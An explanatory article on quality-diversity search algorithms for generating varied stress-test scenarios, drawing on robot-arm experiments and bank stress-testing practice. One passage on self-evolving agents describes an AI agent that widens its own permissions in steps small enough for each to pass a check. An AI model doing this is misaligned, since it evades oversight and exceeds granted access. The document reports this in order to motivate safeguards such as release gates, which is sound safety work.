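# Quality-diversity search for stress-test scenarios: generating varied shocks to evaluate automated systems

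## What is a stress-test scenario, and why look for many different ones?

A stress test puts a system under severe pressure to find out whether it holds. Engineers strain building materials, cardiologists put patients on treadmills, and bank supervisors estimate how much money a bank would lose in a deep recession. Somebody has to choose the pressure, and that choice limits what the test can reveal. Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that could make part of the choice. It returns a large collection of good answers that differ from one another, whereas an ordinary optimisation algorithm looks for the single best answer. In stress testing, a "good" answer is a set of conditions under which the system does badly, so the search returns many different ways to make it fail.

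The full method would generate sudden shocks (a new regulation, a market crash, the collapse of a business partner), store the conditions that caused trouble, and rerun them repeatedly on an automated system that keeps changing, to check that it stays within fixed bounds. Nobody appears to have published a system that does all of this. The design combines work from separate literatures, and its parts are at very different stages of development. Quality-diversity search has the best record. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, reviews work in which it exposed unknown failures in robots that work with people, and points to uses on autonomous cars and language models. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to learned control programs.

 

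Bank supervisors have years of experience writing plausible shocks. The checks that a self-modifying program must pass before a change takes effect are much newer, and most papers on them date from 2026.

Van Loo, in *Stress Testing Governance*, traces stress testing to sixteenth-century engineers who wanted to know whether a structure would survive a storm, an earthquake or a flood. According to *Stress testing of banks* (Dent, Westwood and Segoviano, 2016), banks' trading desks took up the idea in the early 1990s, asking what a repeat of past market crashes would do to their current holdings. Supervisors made little use of such tests until the financial crisis. In early 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested the largest American banks against the same recession scenario and published each bank's results. European authorities followed that year, and the Bank of England began its programme in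 2014.

### The vocabulary

Suppose a chain of bakeries lets software order its flour and pay its bills. The software is the system under test, meaning the automated system whose behaviour somebody wants to probe. A scenario is a full description of the conditions in which the system runs. Here, it would cover a year of flour prices, customers and deliveries, including what goes wrong and on which day. A shock is a sudden change from outside the system.

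Shocks come in three kinds here. A regulatory shock is a new rule, such as a city ban on lorries in the centre before noon, which stops flour from arriving in time for the morning's baking. A market shock is an abrupt move in prices or demand, as when a bad harvest doubles the price of flour within a week. A counterparty failure happens when the other party to a contract collapses. For example, a mill takes a deposit for three months of flour, then goes bankrupt and keeps the deposit.

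An invariant is a condition that must hold in every version of the system and in every scenario. For the bakeries, it might be that the bank account never falls below zero. Choosing the invariant matters as much as choosing the shocks, because a system can stay within one bound and still fail in another way. In *The future of stress testing*, a speech for the Bank of England, Benjamin gives the example of Credit Suisse, which passed many stress tests before it failed for reasons other than a lack of capital.

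Finally, an evolving system is one whose code, instructions, memory or learned parameters change after its first test. The ordering software would be an evolving system if it rewrote its purchasing rules every month.

To generate scenarios, a computer needs them expressed as numbers. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, write a scenario as a pair (θ, φ), where θ lists the settings of a simulated person and φ lists the settings of the environment, such as where objects stand on a table. The robot's program is in neither list and stays fixed while the scenario varies, so one can trace a difference in outcome to a difference in conditions.

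### Four ways to choose

Experts traditionally write a few scenarios by hand. For its 2026 test of 32 banks, the Federal Reserve (2026) described a global recession in which US unemployment peaks at 10 percent and house prices fall by about 30 percent. For banks with the relevant business, it added a market shock and the default of their largest counterparty. Anyone can read and debate such a scenario, and results are comparable because every bank faces the same recession.

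Stress-test scenarios written by experts cover only the risks the experts wrote down. In *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, Barr (2023), then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, conceded that one scenario cannot cover the plausible risks of all large banks. Three large banks had failed that spring without a severe recession. The official scenario had to include high unemployment and falling house prices, which have historically come with low inflation and falling interest rates, but the banks failed under very different conditions. Barr also worried that testing the same risks every year makes the test predictable, and that banks may concentrate their holdings in assets it treats lightly. Van Loo complains more broadly that stress tests across government are unimaginative.

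Barr suggested that bank supervisors may need only a fairly small set of scenarios to capture most outcomes, because banks have a limited number of business models and a limited number of variables drive their losses. This is a serious argument against automated search where people already understand how a system fails, but it is weaker for new software, whose failures nobody has catalogued. Nikolaidis imagines a kitchen robot that performs well in trials with several users. In a real home, the stove is far from the sink, and one day the user forgets to empty a pot of boiling water. The robot reaches for the stove, hits the limit of its strength and drops the pot. Each condition is ordinary alone, so an expert would have had to think of both together to predict the failure.

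Drawing scenarios at random doesn't depend on anyone's imagination, but it covers a narrower range of conditions than one might expect. Fontaine and Nikolaidis measured this with a simulated person who steers a robot arm towards one of two or three bottles with a joystick, while the robot guesses which bottle the person wants and helps. A scenario scores higher the longer the arm takes, up to a limit of ten seconds. The researchers wanted slow runs across a range of conditions, so they picked two properties at a time, such as the distance between bottles and the noise in the person's steering, and divided the possible combinations into cells. Coverage is the share of cells for which a method found any scenario. Each method had 10,000 simulated runs per trial, and the figures are averages over five trials.

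| Method | Bottle distance and user rationality, 2 bottles | Bottle distance and steering noise, 2 bottles | Bottle distance and steering noise, 3 bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22.3% | 48.4% | 41.9% |
| Optimiser for the slowest run | 24.8% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Quality-diversity search | 62.8% | 63.0% | 57.4% |

("Rationality" is an estimate of how directly the person steers for the bottle.) Random sampling does poorly because it produces very few extreme cases, which are the ones a designer would most like to see. The average of twenty fair dice is nearly always close to 3.5, even though every face of each die is equally likely. Similarly, evenly scattered bottles produce distances that cluster around a typical value, and five random wobbles in the steering hardly ever cancel out into a nearly perfect path. Sampling from a realistic model of human behaviour also mostly shows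 the system's expected behaviour and seldom reaches the extremes.

An optimiser concentrates its search where the scores are high, so in two of the three comparisons it covered fewer cells than random sampling. The more basic problem is that it searches for the worst scenario. Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that this scenario is usually easy to find and unlikely to happen, such as when the person pushes the joystick steadily in the wrong direction. For the bakeries, it would be the day on which every mill goes bankrupt and all the customers stay at home. No ordering software could handle that, so the owner would learn nothing about how to improve it.

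Adaptive stress testing partly answers this objection by looking for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the method for autonomous vehicles and similar systems. It searches using reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training. Finding the most likely failure also tells us about the others, since none can be more likely. But the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and it can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall. It also concentrates on one failure, when a system may have several unrelated faults.

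Collecting more failures does not by itself solve this problem. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) notes that two failing scenes may differ only in the angle of a piece of luggage, and such near-copies do little to help an engineer locate a fault. *Dynasto* (2026), a study of automated driving, therefore grouped similar failures into clusters and counted the clusters. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new scenarios from successful old ones, found slightly more clusters than random sampling, but the difference was not statistically significant. So a search that aims only at failure may find little more variety than random sampling does.

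Quality-diversity search makes variety part of the goal by trying to fill every cell with the worst scenario it can find there. Besides achieving a higher percentage in the robot experiment, it found failures in cells where the simulated person steered almost perfectly. When the researchers replayed these failures, they saw two bottles standing one behind the other. The arm approached the nearer bottle on its way to the farther one, calculated that the nearer one was very probably the goal, and stopped. The researchers traced the fault to a formula that strongly favoured nearby goals over distant ones. In the cases they examined, the robot reached the right bottle once they removed the responsible term. They also reproduced some of the generated scenarios on a real robot. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing hard on the joystick, so the fault was mostly a nuisance. An optimiser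 looking only for the worst score would not have favoured this failure over any other, because each trial ended at ten seconds and every complete failure got the same score.

People must choose which properties the method should vary, so it can miss others that matter. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had not chosen bottle alignment and noticed it only when they watched the replays; they proposed a measure of it for a follow-up. A filled cell shows that a failure can occur in the simulator, but not how often it would occur outside. They also left realism for later work, an omission that would be hard to accept for economic shocks.

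### When the system keeps changing

All of this assumes that the system doesn't change after it is tested, because a pass applies only to the version tested. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies that buy and guarantee mortgages, are an example. A federal regulator ran quarterly stress tests on them from 2002, and for 24 quarters in a row both held far more capital than the test required. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

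Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed what went wrong. The regulator had estimated its model on mortgages from 1979 to 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices changed substantially. Defaults in the crisis were four to five times the forecast. The test also covered only the loans on the companies' books that day and ignored those they would add later, although loans from 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. The scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices rose for ten quarters and then fell by 11 percent, while the real fall was 18 percent. Frame and colleagues found that the shortfall would have been visible at the end of 2006 if the test had used an updated model, extra variables such as credit scores, and the actual path of house prices.

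Software can change after testing much faster than a mortgage portfolio can. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that a safety certificate for a self-changing agent (a language model that acts through tools) covers only the exact state that evaluators saw. It describes an agent that widens its own permissions in steps small enough for each to pass a check on its own. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that an agent must remain safe after every update in its history, because an update that helped with one task may rely on assumptions that fail in the next.

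Checking each update is hard because two updates can look identical to the checker and still differ in safety. *DoppelVet* (2026) builds an alternative that the checker cannot tell apart from the proposed update, then runs both from the same starting state before the update becomes permanent. Over ten rounds of self-updating, the share of runs in which safety degraded fell from 30.39 percent to 0.43 percent. There is also a statistical problem, which Sengupta (2026) describes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*. Most guarantees from learning theory fail when the agent produces the data and the evaluator used to judge it. Sengupta therefore requires every change to pass a fixed check, called a gate. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) similarly re-checks a small set of invariants at each release.

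Updates to a system are a further reason to collect varied scenarios. An update may fix every weakness revealed by the old version's worst scenarios, yet introduce a new one in conditions that the old version handled comfortably. A useful collection therefore has to include scenarios in which the system did not fail. So far, this argument rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments, because the robots in the work that Nikolaidis reviews ran fixed programs while the search varied their environments.

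## How does quality-diversity search work?

A quality-diversity search computes two kinds of number for each scenario it tries. The objective is the number it tries to raise, which here is how badly the system performs. A measure describes a property that the user wants to vary across scenarios, and the search does not favor high or low values of it. For the bakeries' ordering software, the objective could be the money the chain loses in a simulated year, and the measures could be the average price of flour and the number of days without flour. The search should find costly years at every combination of flour price and shortage, including years in which flour is cheap and nearly always arrives on time.

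Measures vary continuously, so no computer could store a scenario for every value. Most algorithms cut the range of each measure into intervals, which divides the space of measures into cells, like the squares on a street map. The archive is the stored collection, with room for one scenario per cell. The scenario in a cell is its elite, the one with the highest objective of all those that have landed there so far. Let θ stand for all the settings of a scenario (people and surroundings together) and f(θ) for its objective. With M cells, and θᵢ as the elite of cell i, the search tries to

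maximise f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M),

where an empty cell counts as zero. This sum is the QD-score. It goes up when the search fills a new cell and also when it finds a worse year for a cell that already has one. Coverage, the share of cells that hold a scenario, ignores how bad the scenarios are. Papers usually report both, because the QD-score can hide a large difference: ten cells with a loss of 10 each add up to the same score as two cells with a loss of 50.

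Papers use different names for measures, including "features", "descriptors", "behavior characteristics" and "outcomes" (Qin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026, *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization*).

### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search grew out of novelty search, which the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published in 2011. Novelty search has no objective and rewards a candidate only for being unlike earlier ones. A candidate's score is its average distance, in the space of measures, to its nearest neighbours in an archive of past finds. This works well on deceptive problems, such as a maze with a dead end beside the exit. A program that always tries to get closer to the exit can get stuck in the dead end, but one that keeps looking for new places eventually leaves it.

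Novelty alone doesn't make a candidate good, so Lehman and Stanley brought the objective back but let each candidate compete only with its 15 nearest neighbours. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains the reasoning with animals. If bacteria and butterflies have to race against bears and badgers, the search will never find the fastest butterfly. The drawback of local competition is that the neighbours change as the archive grows, so the search may crowd into one region, leave it for an emptier one and later come back.

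Mouret and Clune replaced the shifting neighbourhoods with fixed cells in MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), which remains the standard starting point. The algorithm compares each new candidate only with the current occupant of its cell, which it finds with a single look-up. The term "quality diversity" dates from the same year, and Qin and colleagues count 716 publications on the subject from 2015 to 2024.

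### MAP-Elites by hand

MAP-Elites begins with a batch of random scenarios. It simulates each one, records its objective and measures, and places it in the matching cell. Then it repeats these steps. It picks one of the elites at random, copies it and adds a little random noise to every setting, giving θ′ = θ + σN(0, I), where N(0, I) is a fresh draw from a bell curve for each setting and σ sets the step size. It simulates the new scenario and finds the cell that matches its measures. If the cell is empty, the new scenario goes in. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the scenario with the higher objective and discards the other.

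Suppose a bakery scenario consists of twelve monthly flour prices and the dates on which four mills close. The average price can be 0 to 60 percent above normal, and the bakeries can go without flour for 0 to 29 days. Cutting each range into three equal parts gives nine cells. The table shows an invented run with three random seeds and four cycles.

| Scenario | Source | Price above normal | Days without flour | Loss (thousand euros) | Result | QD-score |
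|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | 27% | 4 | 12 | fills an empty cell | 12 |
| B | random | 33% | 12 | 30 | fills an empty cell | 42 |
| C | random | 37% | 7 | 20 | replaces A | 50 |
| D | copy of C | 41% | 8 | 26 | fills an empty cell | 76 |
| E | copy of B | 34% | 15 | 24 | loses to B | 76 |
| F | copy of D | 43% | 11 | 41 | fills an empty cell | 117 |
| G | copy of F | 39% | 13 | 37 | replaces B | 124 |

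At the end, four of the nine cells hold a scenario, so coverage is 44 percent. The last row shows why the archive helps the search as well as recording it. Varying B itself failed to produce a worse scenario. The improvement came from C by way of D and F, two scenarios with more expensive flour that belong to other cells. Researchers call such intermediate finds stepping stones. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some elites in an experiment with small neural networks. Most elites had a parent nearby, but over many generations their lineages passed through distant parts of the archive. MAP-Elites also found a better single network than an algorithm that looked only for the best one. Mouret and Clune published these results as a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments.

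Five cells are still empty in the example, and we cannot determine why from the archive alone. Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons, which mean very different things for a stress test: there may be no scenario with those measures, or the search may have failed to find one.

The procedure also assumes that a scenario gives the same result every time. If the system behaves differently from run to run, one unlucky run can put a usually harmless scenario in a cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis, whose robot-arm scenarios were deterministic, suggest averaging several runs of each scenario when results vary.

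### Why random sampling misses most cells

Without this cycle, thousands of randomly drawn scenarios would bunch together like the averages of dice in the previous section. In the bakery example, if each monthly price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60 percent above normal, a single month has a standard deviation of 60/√12, or about 17 points. Averaging twelve independent months divides this by another √12, which leaves 5 points around a mean of 30. More than 95 percent of the scenarios therefore have an average in the middle third of the price range, about one in 45 reaches the top third, and roughly one in 117,000 averages above 50 percent. The bunching gets stronger as a measure combines more settings.

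MAP-Elites gets further because it can reach a remote cell in small steps rather than in one jump. Once its archive contains a scenario at 37 percent, a small change can produce one at 41 percent, and the next change can start from there. Mouret and Clune describe the archive filling towards its corners in this way.

Quality-diversity search is useful when a measure depends on many settings at once, or on how the system reacts, so that nobody knows in advance which settings lead to which cell. It is unnecessary if a person can set the measures directly, a point Mouret and Clune make about their own algorithm. For example, if only the size of one price jump varied, it would be simpler to try every size in turn.

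### The robot-arm experiment

Fontaine and Nikolaidis's study of a joystick-controlled robot arm, described in the previous section, used a quality-diversity algorithm called MAP-Elites. With two bottles, a scenario is a list of nine numbers. Four give the bottles' positions within an area of 25 by 20 centimetres. The other five give how far the person's path deviates sideways from a straight line to the goal, up to 5 centimetres, at each of five points along the line.

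Two of the three measures are calculated directly from these numbers. The first is the distance between the person's bottle and the nearest other bottle, divided into 25 intervals. The second is the steering noise, √(d₁² + … + d₅²), where each d is one of the sideways pushes. It is divided into 100 intervals. The third, rationality, is estimated statistically from the person's movements and divided into 101 intervals. The archive for distance and rationality therefore has 25 × 101 = 2,525 cells.

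MAP-Elites started from 100 random scenarios and then varied its elites, with steps of about 1 centimetre for the bottles and 5 millimetres for the pushes. It was compared with CMA-ES, a strong general-purpose optimiser. A trial of 10,000 simulations took about 20 minutes on 100 parallel threads.

For distance and rationality, where MAP-Elites covered nearly three times as many cells as random sampling, the QD-scores were 10,128 for MAP-Elites, 3,464 for random sampling and 4,540 for CMA-ES. Dividing each score by the number of filled cells shows that the average elite took about 6.4 seconds for MAP-Elites, 6.2 for random sampling and 7.3 for CMA-ES. MAP-Elites scored highest because it found scenarios for far more cells, even though its average elite was milder than CMA-ES's.

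No search could fill every cell in this experiment. Two bottles cannot stand in the same place, so the cells for the smallest distances must stay empty.

Some of the failures were predictable, such as the robot going to the wrong bottle because a person steered wildly. The surprising failure happened when two bottles were in line and the person steered almost perfectly. It came from the robot's cost function, the formula it uses to estimate the effort remaining to reach each bottle. The cost is constant while the arm is far from a bottle. Once the arm is near, the cost drops to a smaller amount that shrinks as the arm gets closer. As the arm approached the front bottle, that bottle's cost fell sharply, so the robot mistook it for the goal.

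The arm's movement is the sum of the robot's command and the person's. The simulated person pushed less as the arm neared the next point on the path, so the robot's pull towards the front bottle cancelled the push and the arm stopped. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest that the distance at which the cost starts to fall should depend on how far apart the bottles are. Their runs on a real arm make it unlikely that the problem was an artifact of the simulator.

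The same search can compare two systems. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also ran it on a second robot program, which blends the person's command with the robot's. If the person steered around one side of an obstacle and the robot around the other, the blended command sent the robot straight into it, though either path alone was safe.

### CMA-ME: searching for what improves the archive

MAP-Elites adds random noise without favoring more promising directions, which becomes inefficient when scenarios have many settings. Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, measured this on a test function with two measures, each the sum of half the settings. MAP-Elites filled 40 percent of the cells when there were 20 settings, but only 16 percent when there were 100.

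Their alternative, CMA-ME, borrows its way of moving from CMA-ES. That optimiser draws a cloud of candidates around a central point and ranks them by the objective. It then shifts the centre towards the best candidates and stretches the cloud in the directions that worked. CMA-ME keeps this machinery but ranks by archive improvement:

Δ = f(θ′) − f(θₑ),

where θ′ is the new scenario and θₑ is the elite of the cell it lands in. Nikolaidis explains the choice with a line of algebra. Putting θ′ in the archive adds f(θ′) to the QD-score and removes f(θₑ), so the score changes by exactly Δ. A search that moves towards larger values of Δ is therefore climbing the QD-score itself.

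In the original version, scenarios that open a new cell rank above all those that improve a filled one. Several clouds, which Fontaine and colleagues call emitters, run side by side. When an emitter stops improving the archive, it restarts from a random elite.

With 20 settings, CMA-ME raised coverage on the test function from 40 to 60 percent. A harder trial searched for neural networks that play the online card game Hearthstone well in different styles. The measures were average hand size and game length. After 50,000 candidates, CMA-ME had filled 29 percent of the cells, compared with 21 percent for MAP-Elites, and its QD-score was more than twice as high. Its best player won 64 percent of games, while the best from MAP-Elites won 49 percent.

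This advantage depends on the number of cells in the grid. In later tests on the same family of functions, CMA-ME did worse than MAP-Elites when the grid had 100 by 100 cells instead of 500 by 500. With larger cells, a few new solutions change the archive so quickly that the emitter can't adapt in time.

### CMA-MAE: a threshold that rises slowly

CMA-ME also tends to leave good regions too early. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022) gives the example of a cell whose elite scores 0.3. A new scenario scores 99, an improvement of 98.7, and the search moves towards it. The next scenario in that cell scores 100, the best yet, but it improves the archive by only 1, so the search moves elsewhere.

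Their algorithm, CMA-MAE, compares a new scenario with a threshold tₑ for the cell instead of with the elite. The threshold starts at the lowest possible score. Whenever a scenario beats it, it moves part of the way towards that scenario's score:

tₑ ← (1 − α)tₑ + αf(θ′).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the search finds a scenario with a score of 100 in the same cell five times in a row.

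| Find | Threshold before the find | Improvement in CMA-MAE | Improvement in CMA-ME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 0 |

CMA-ME stops rewarding solutions with the same score in a cell after the first find, while CMA-MAE reduces the reward gradually. At α = 0.01, the value used in most of the published experiments, the tenth such find would still earn about 91% of the first one's reward. With α = 0 the threshold never moves and the algorithm becomes an ordinary optimiser, while with α = 1 it behaves like CMA-ME.

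The slow threshold also affects how the search handles tied scores, and this second effect matters more for stress tests. Failures often have identical scores, as they did in the robot-arm experiment, and a simulation that stops at bankruptcy may give every bankruptcy the same loss. CMA-ME gets no guidance from such a flat objective once the nearby cells are full, because every further failure brings zero improvement and no direction looks better than another.

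In CMA-MAE, again starting from a threshold of 0, if a cell has already received k failures scoring 10 each, another such failure counts as an improvement of 10(1 − α)ᵏ. The improvement is larger in cells with fewer visits, so ranking by improvement sends the search to the least-visited cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that this holds for any flat objective when α lies strictly between 0 and 1. Nikolaidis calls this property critical for scenario generation, since a search that gets stuck among equal failures will not find the other types.

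On a test function that is flat over a wide range, CMA-MAE filled 79 percent of the cells after 10,000 rounds, compared with 47 percent for MAP-Elites and 35 percent for CMA-ME. The exact learning rate (α) made little difference between 0.001 and 0.1, where coverage stayed between 78 and 83 percent, but coverage fell to 34 percent at α = 1 and to 19 percent at α = 0. In another benchmark, which collects the positions a jointed arm can reach, CMA-MAE filled 79.24 percent of the cells. The maximum possible was 80.24 percent, a limit that can be calculated for few real problems.

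A new scenario only needs to beat the threshold, so it can replace a better one. In the example above, the threshold is 50 after the first find, so a scenario scoring 60 would replace the one scoring 100. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore kept the best scenario of each cell separately for their comparisons. Anyone who wants a record of the worst cases would have to do the same.

All these algorithms work best with few measures. At ten intervals per measure, two measures give 100 cells and six give a million. If the number of cells is fixed instead, each cell gets larger as measures are added. Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, still treat CMA-MAE as state of the art among methods that use only a system's inputs and outputs, but they show that it stalls with ten measures. The number of different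 cells reached by the 540 scenarios in each round fell to about 30. Scenarios in the same cell share a threshold, so the thresholds don't show which of them are closer to unexplored areas. Their method replaces the thresholds with a neural network whose output changes smoothly from point to point. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, don't use cells.

### Replacing most simulations with predictions

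Running ten thousand simulations is practical when each lasts a few seconds. For slower systems, researchers train a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts the objective and the measures from a scenario's settings. A good surrogate needs varied examples to learn from, but producing varied examples is the purpose of the search. Researchers therefore build the surrogate and the set of examples together, in two nested loops.

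In the inner loop, a quality-diversity algorithm fills a provisional archive using only the network's predictions. These predictions are poor at first, so many of the scenarios would turn out differently in the real simulator. In the outer loop, the program runs a sample from the provisional archive in that simulator. The results go into a second archive, which holds only simulated outcomes and is the one the user receives. The program also adds the results to the training data and retrains the network. If the network wrongly predicted a disaster, the search will probably have picked that scenario, and simulating it provides data to correct the error. Nikolaidis reports that emptying the provisional archive after each round helps, because each new version of the network leads the search to different cells.

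Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tried this on the joystick task and a longer one in which a person labels packages while a robot stamps them. They limited each method to 10,000 real simulations. On the joystick task, the versions with a surrogate reached higher QD-scores than CMA-MAE, MAP-Elites and random sampling. On the package task, they did so with one pair of measures but did no better than MAP-Elites with the other, probably because small shifts of the objects were already enough to vary the length of the robot's path.

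Training and running the network also takes time, so the surrogate reduced total computing time only on the package task, where one simulation lasts a couple of minutes. On the joystick task, where a simulation lasts a few seconds, it only reduced the number of simulations.

The joystick results also show that the robot had looked safe under some conditions because MAP-Elites had missed its failures. In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's archives, the arm worked quickly when the bottles stood far apart and the person steered almost perfectly, and they described it as efficient there. When Bhatt and colleagues repeated the MAP-Elites search, it again found no failures in that corner of the archive, but their surrogate-assisted searches found some with the same number of simulations.

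## How can a new rule, a market shock or a failed counterparty be written so that a search can vary it?

A quality-diversity search has to be able to change a scenario slightly and run it. That was easy for the robot arm, whose scenarios were lists of nine numbers. A price fall can also be written as numbers, but a bankruptcy spreads through a web of debts, and a new rule is usually a piece of text. Bank supervisors, economists who study debt networks and designers of software benchmarks have each found ways to write down one of these. Nobody appears to have tested a search that combines all three.

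The rest of this section uses an invented company that lets a program, the treasury agent, manage its money. The company holds €20 million in cash, €60 million in bonds, and claims of €8 million, €6 million and €6 million on three other firms, A, B and C. It owes €80 million, so its capital, the amount that would remain if it paid all its debts, is €20 million.

Within 20 days, bond prices fall by 10 percent and A goes bankrupt. Its creditors are due to recover half their money. A new rule also requires the company to deposit 5 in cash with a clearing house as margin, which is security against losses on its trades.

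| Day | What has happened | Capital | Free cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | bonds down 7% | 15.8 | 20 |
| 10 | bonds down 8%, A fails | 11.2 | 20 |
| 15 | bonds down 9%, margin rule takes effect | 10.6 | 15 |
| 20 | bonds down 10% | 10 | 15 |

The company loses 6 on the bonds and 4 from A's failure, which together halve its capital. The margin rule doesn't reduce capital, because the 5 still belongs to the company, but the agent can't spend it, so free cash falls to 15. A's administrators have not yet paid out the 4 that the company will recover. These figures assume that the agent does nothing for 20 days. In a real run, its trades would change the result.

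### A market shock as a path

The main recession in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) gives values for 28 variables over 13 quarters, or 364 numbers. A search that added separate noise to each number would produce unrealistic paths, such as unemployment that jumps up and down every quarter. It could instead vary a few numbers that describe the shape of a path, like those in the Federal Reserve's proposed guidelines for drawing these paths. For the gap between mortgage rates and government bond yields, the guidelines give ranges for the size of the increase (0.7 to 1.6 percentage points), the quarter of the peak (the third or fourth) and the share of the increase that comes in the first quarter (50 to 70 percent). The 2026 scenario uses 1.3 points, the third quarter and 62 percent.

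A search can vary a description like this because a small change to any of the three numbers gives another smooth path. Share prices in the same scenario fall by about 58 percent over three quarters, with 67 percent of that fall in the first quarter and 17 percent in the second. An index that starts at 100 goes to about 61, then 51, then 42. If the search lowered the 67 percent figure, the index would fall more slowly at first but still end at about 42.

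Banks with large trading businesses need far more detail. The separate market shock for these banks covers more than 20,000 prices, rates and spreads, according to *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the Federal Reserve's 2026 Global Market Shock*, a paper from SIFMA, the American securities industry's association. The Federal Reserve's *Final 2026 Global Market Shock Component* (2026) explains that staff first choose a few main moves: American share prices, a corporate credit spread, the level and slope of Treasury yields, energy and metal prices, and the dollar's rate against the euro. They then use statistical models to work out the rest from how markets moved together in the past. In the 2025 version, each extra point on the main credit spread added about 1.6 points to the spread on BBB-rated corporate bonds and 2.9 points to the spread on riskier BB-rated bonds.

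The Federal Reserve tried ordinary regression and found the shocks too mild, because that method estimates the average response across both calm and stressed periods. For the corporate bonds, it instead uses quantile regression to estimate a response that only one month in ten would exceed.

A search could use this arrangement, varying the main moves and letting the models fill in the others. This keeps the list short, but it builds the historical pattern into every scenario. The search could not find a crash in which BBB and BB spreads moved in opposite directions, even if that would do the most damage.

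Prices alone also don't show whether anyone can sell. The Federal Reserve allows for this by measuring shocks over one month for shares, currencies and government bonds, and over three months for corporate bonds and securitised loans, which take longer to sell or hedge in a crisis. *Bank Stress Testing* (Harrald, 2025), a practitioner's collection of 30 hand-written scenarios, describes a funding freeze more directly. For 30 days, nobody lends to banks without collateral. Those who lend against securities lend only overnight and take an extra 5 to 15 percentage points off the securities' value.

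For the treasury agent, three numbers describe the bond shock: a fall of 10 percent, 20 days to the lowest price, and 70 percent of the fall in the first five days. A fourth number could set the extra discount on a quick sale, which would matter only if the agent sold.

### A failure that spreads

The simplest way to encode a bankruptcy is to name the firm and set the fraction that its creditors recover. This leaves out the possibility that creditors' losses may make them fail too. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out how to settle all the firms' debts at once. A firm that can't pay in full hands over everything it has, its creditors share the money in proportion to their claims, and its owners get nothing.

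Let p̄ᵢ be the total that firm i owes, eᵢ its assets outside the network, and πⱼᵢ the share of firm j's debts that it owes to firm i. The payment pᵢ that firm i makes is then

pᵢ = min(p̄ᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢpⱼ).

Each payment depends on the others, so the task is to find a set of payments that satisfies all these equations together. Eisenberg and Noe proved that one always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one. Their algorithm finds it in rounds:

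1. Assume that every firm pays in full.
2. Find the firms that could not do so even then, and mark them as failed.
3. Work out what the failed firms can pay. If they owe each other money, this means solving a set of linear equations.
4. Check whether the smaller payments make any other firm fail. If they do, mark it and go back to step 3. Otherwise stop.

A failed firm stays failed, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of firms. Several later works build on the method, including *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (2025), which also notes that central banks have included similar network models in their stress tests.

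Bankruptcy itself destroys value through lawyers' fees and hurried sales. *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (2026), a study of hidden losses at banks, uses Rogers and Veraart's extension, in which creditors receive only a set fraction of a failed bank's outside assets and a set fraction of what other banks pay it.

Suppose the three firms in the example look like this before bond prices fall, and that a failed firm loses 20 percent of its assets.

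| Firm | Own assets | Claims | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in property | none | 8 to the company, 8 to B |
| B | 7 in bonds | 8 on A | 6 to the company, 4 to C |
| C | 3 in cash | 4 on B | 6 to the company |

A has 10 and owes 16, so it fails. Bankruptcy takes 2, and the remaining 8 covers half its debts, which gives the 50 percent recovery. B receives 4 instead of 8. Its bonds are now worth 6.3, so it has 10.3 in total, just enough to pay the 10 it owes. C gets its money, and nobody else fails.

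If bonds fall by 15 percent instead of 10, B has only 9.95. It is 0.05 short and fails. Bankruptcy costs reduce the 9.95 to 7.96, and the company receives about 4.8 of the 6 it expected. C still survives. The company loses 9 on its bonds, 4 on A and 1.2 on B, or 14.2 in all. B would have survived either the larger bond fall or A's failure alone, so an expert who tested the shocks one at a time would have concluded that B was safe.

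B's shortage of 0.05 also costs its creditors more than 2. Jumps like this are a reason to be cautious with a surrogate model, which may well smooth over a sudden drop between two of its training examples.

A search could vary the failed firm's own assets, the share lost in bankruptcy and the day of the failure, and take the recovery rate from the clearing calculation. This keeps the payments consistent with one another. If the search set recovery rates freely, the failed firm might pay one creditor half of what it owes and pay nothing to another with the same kind of claim.

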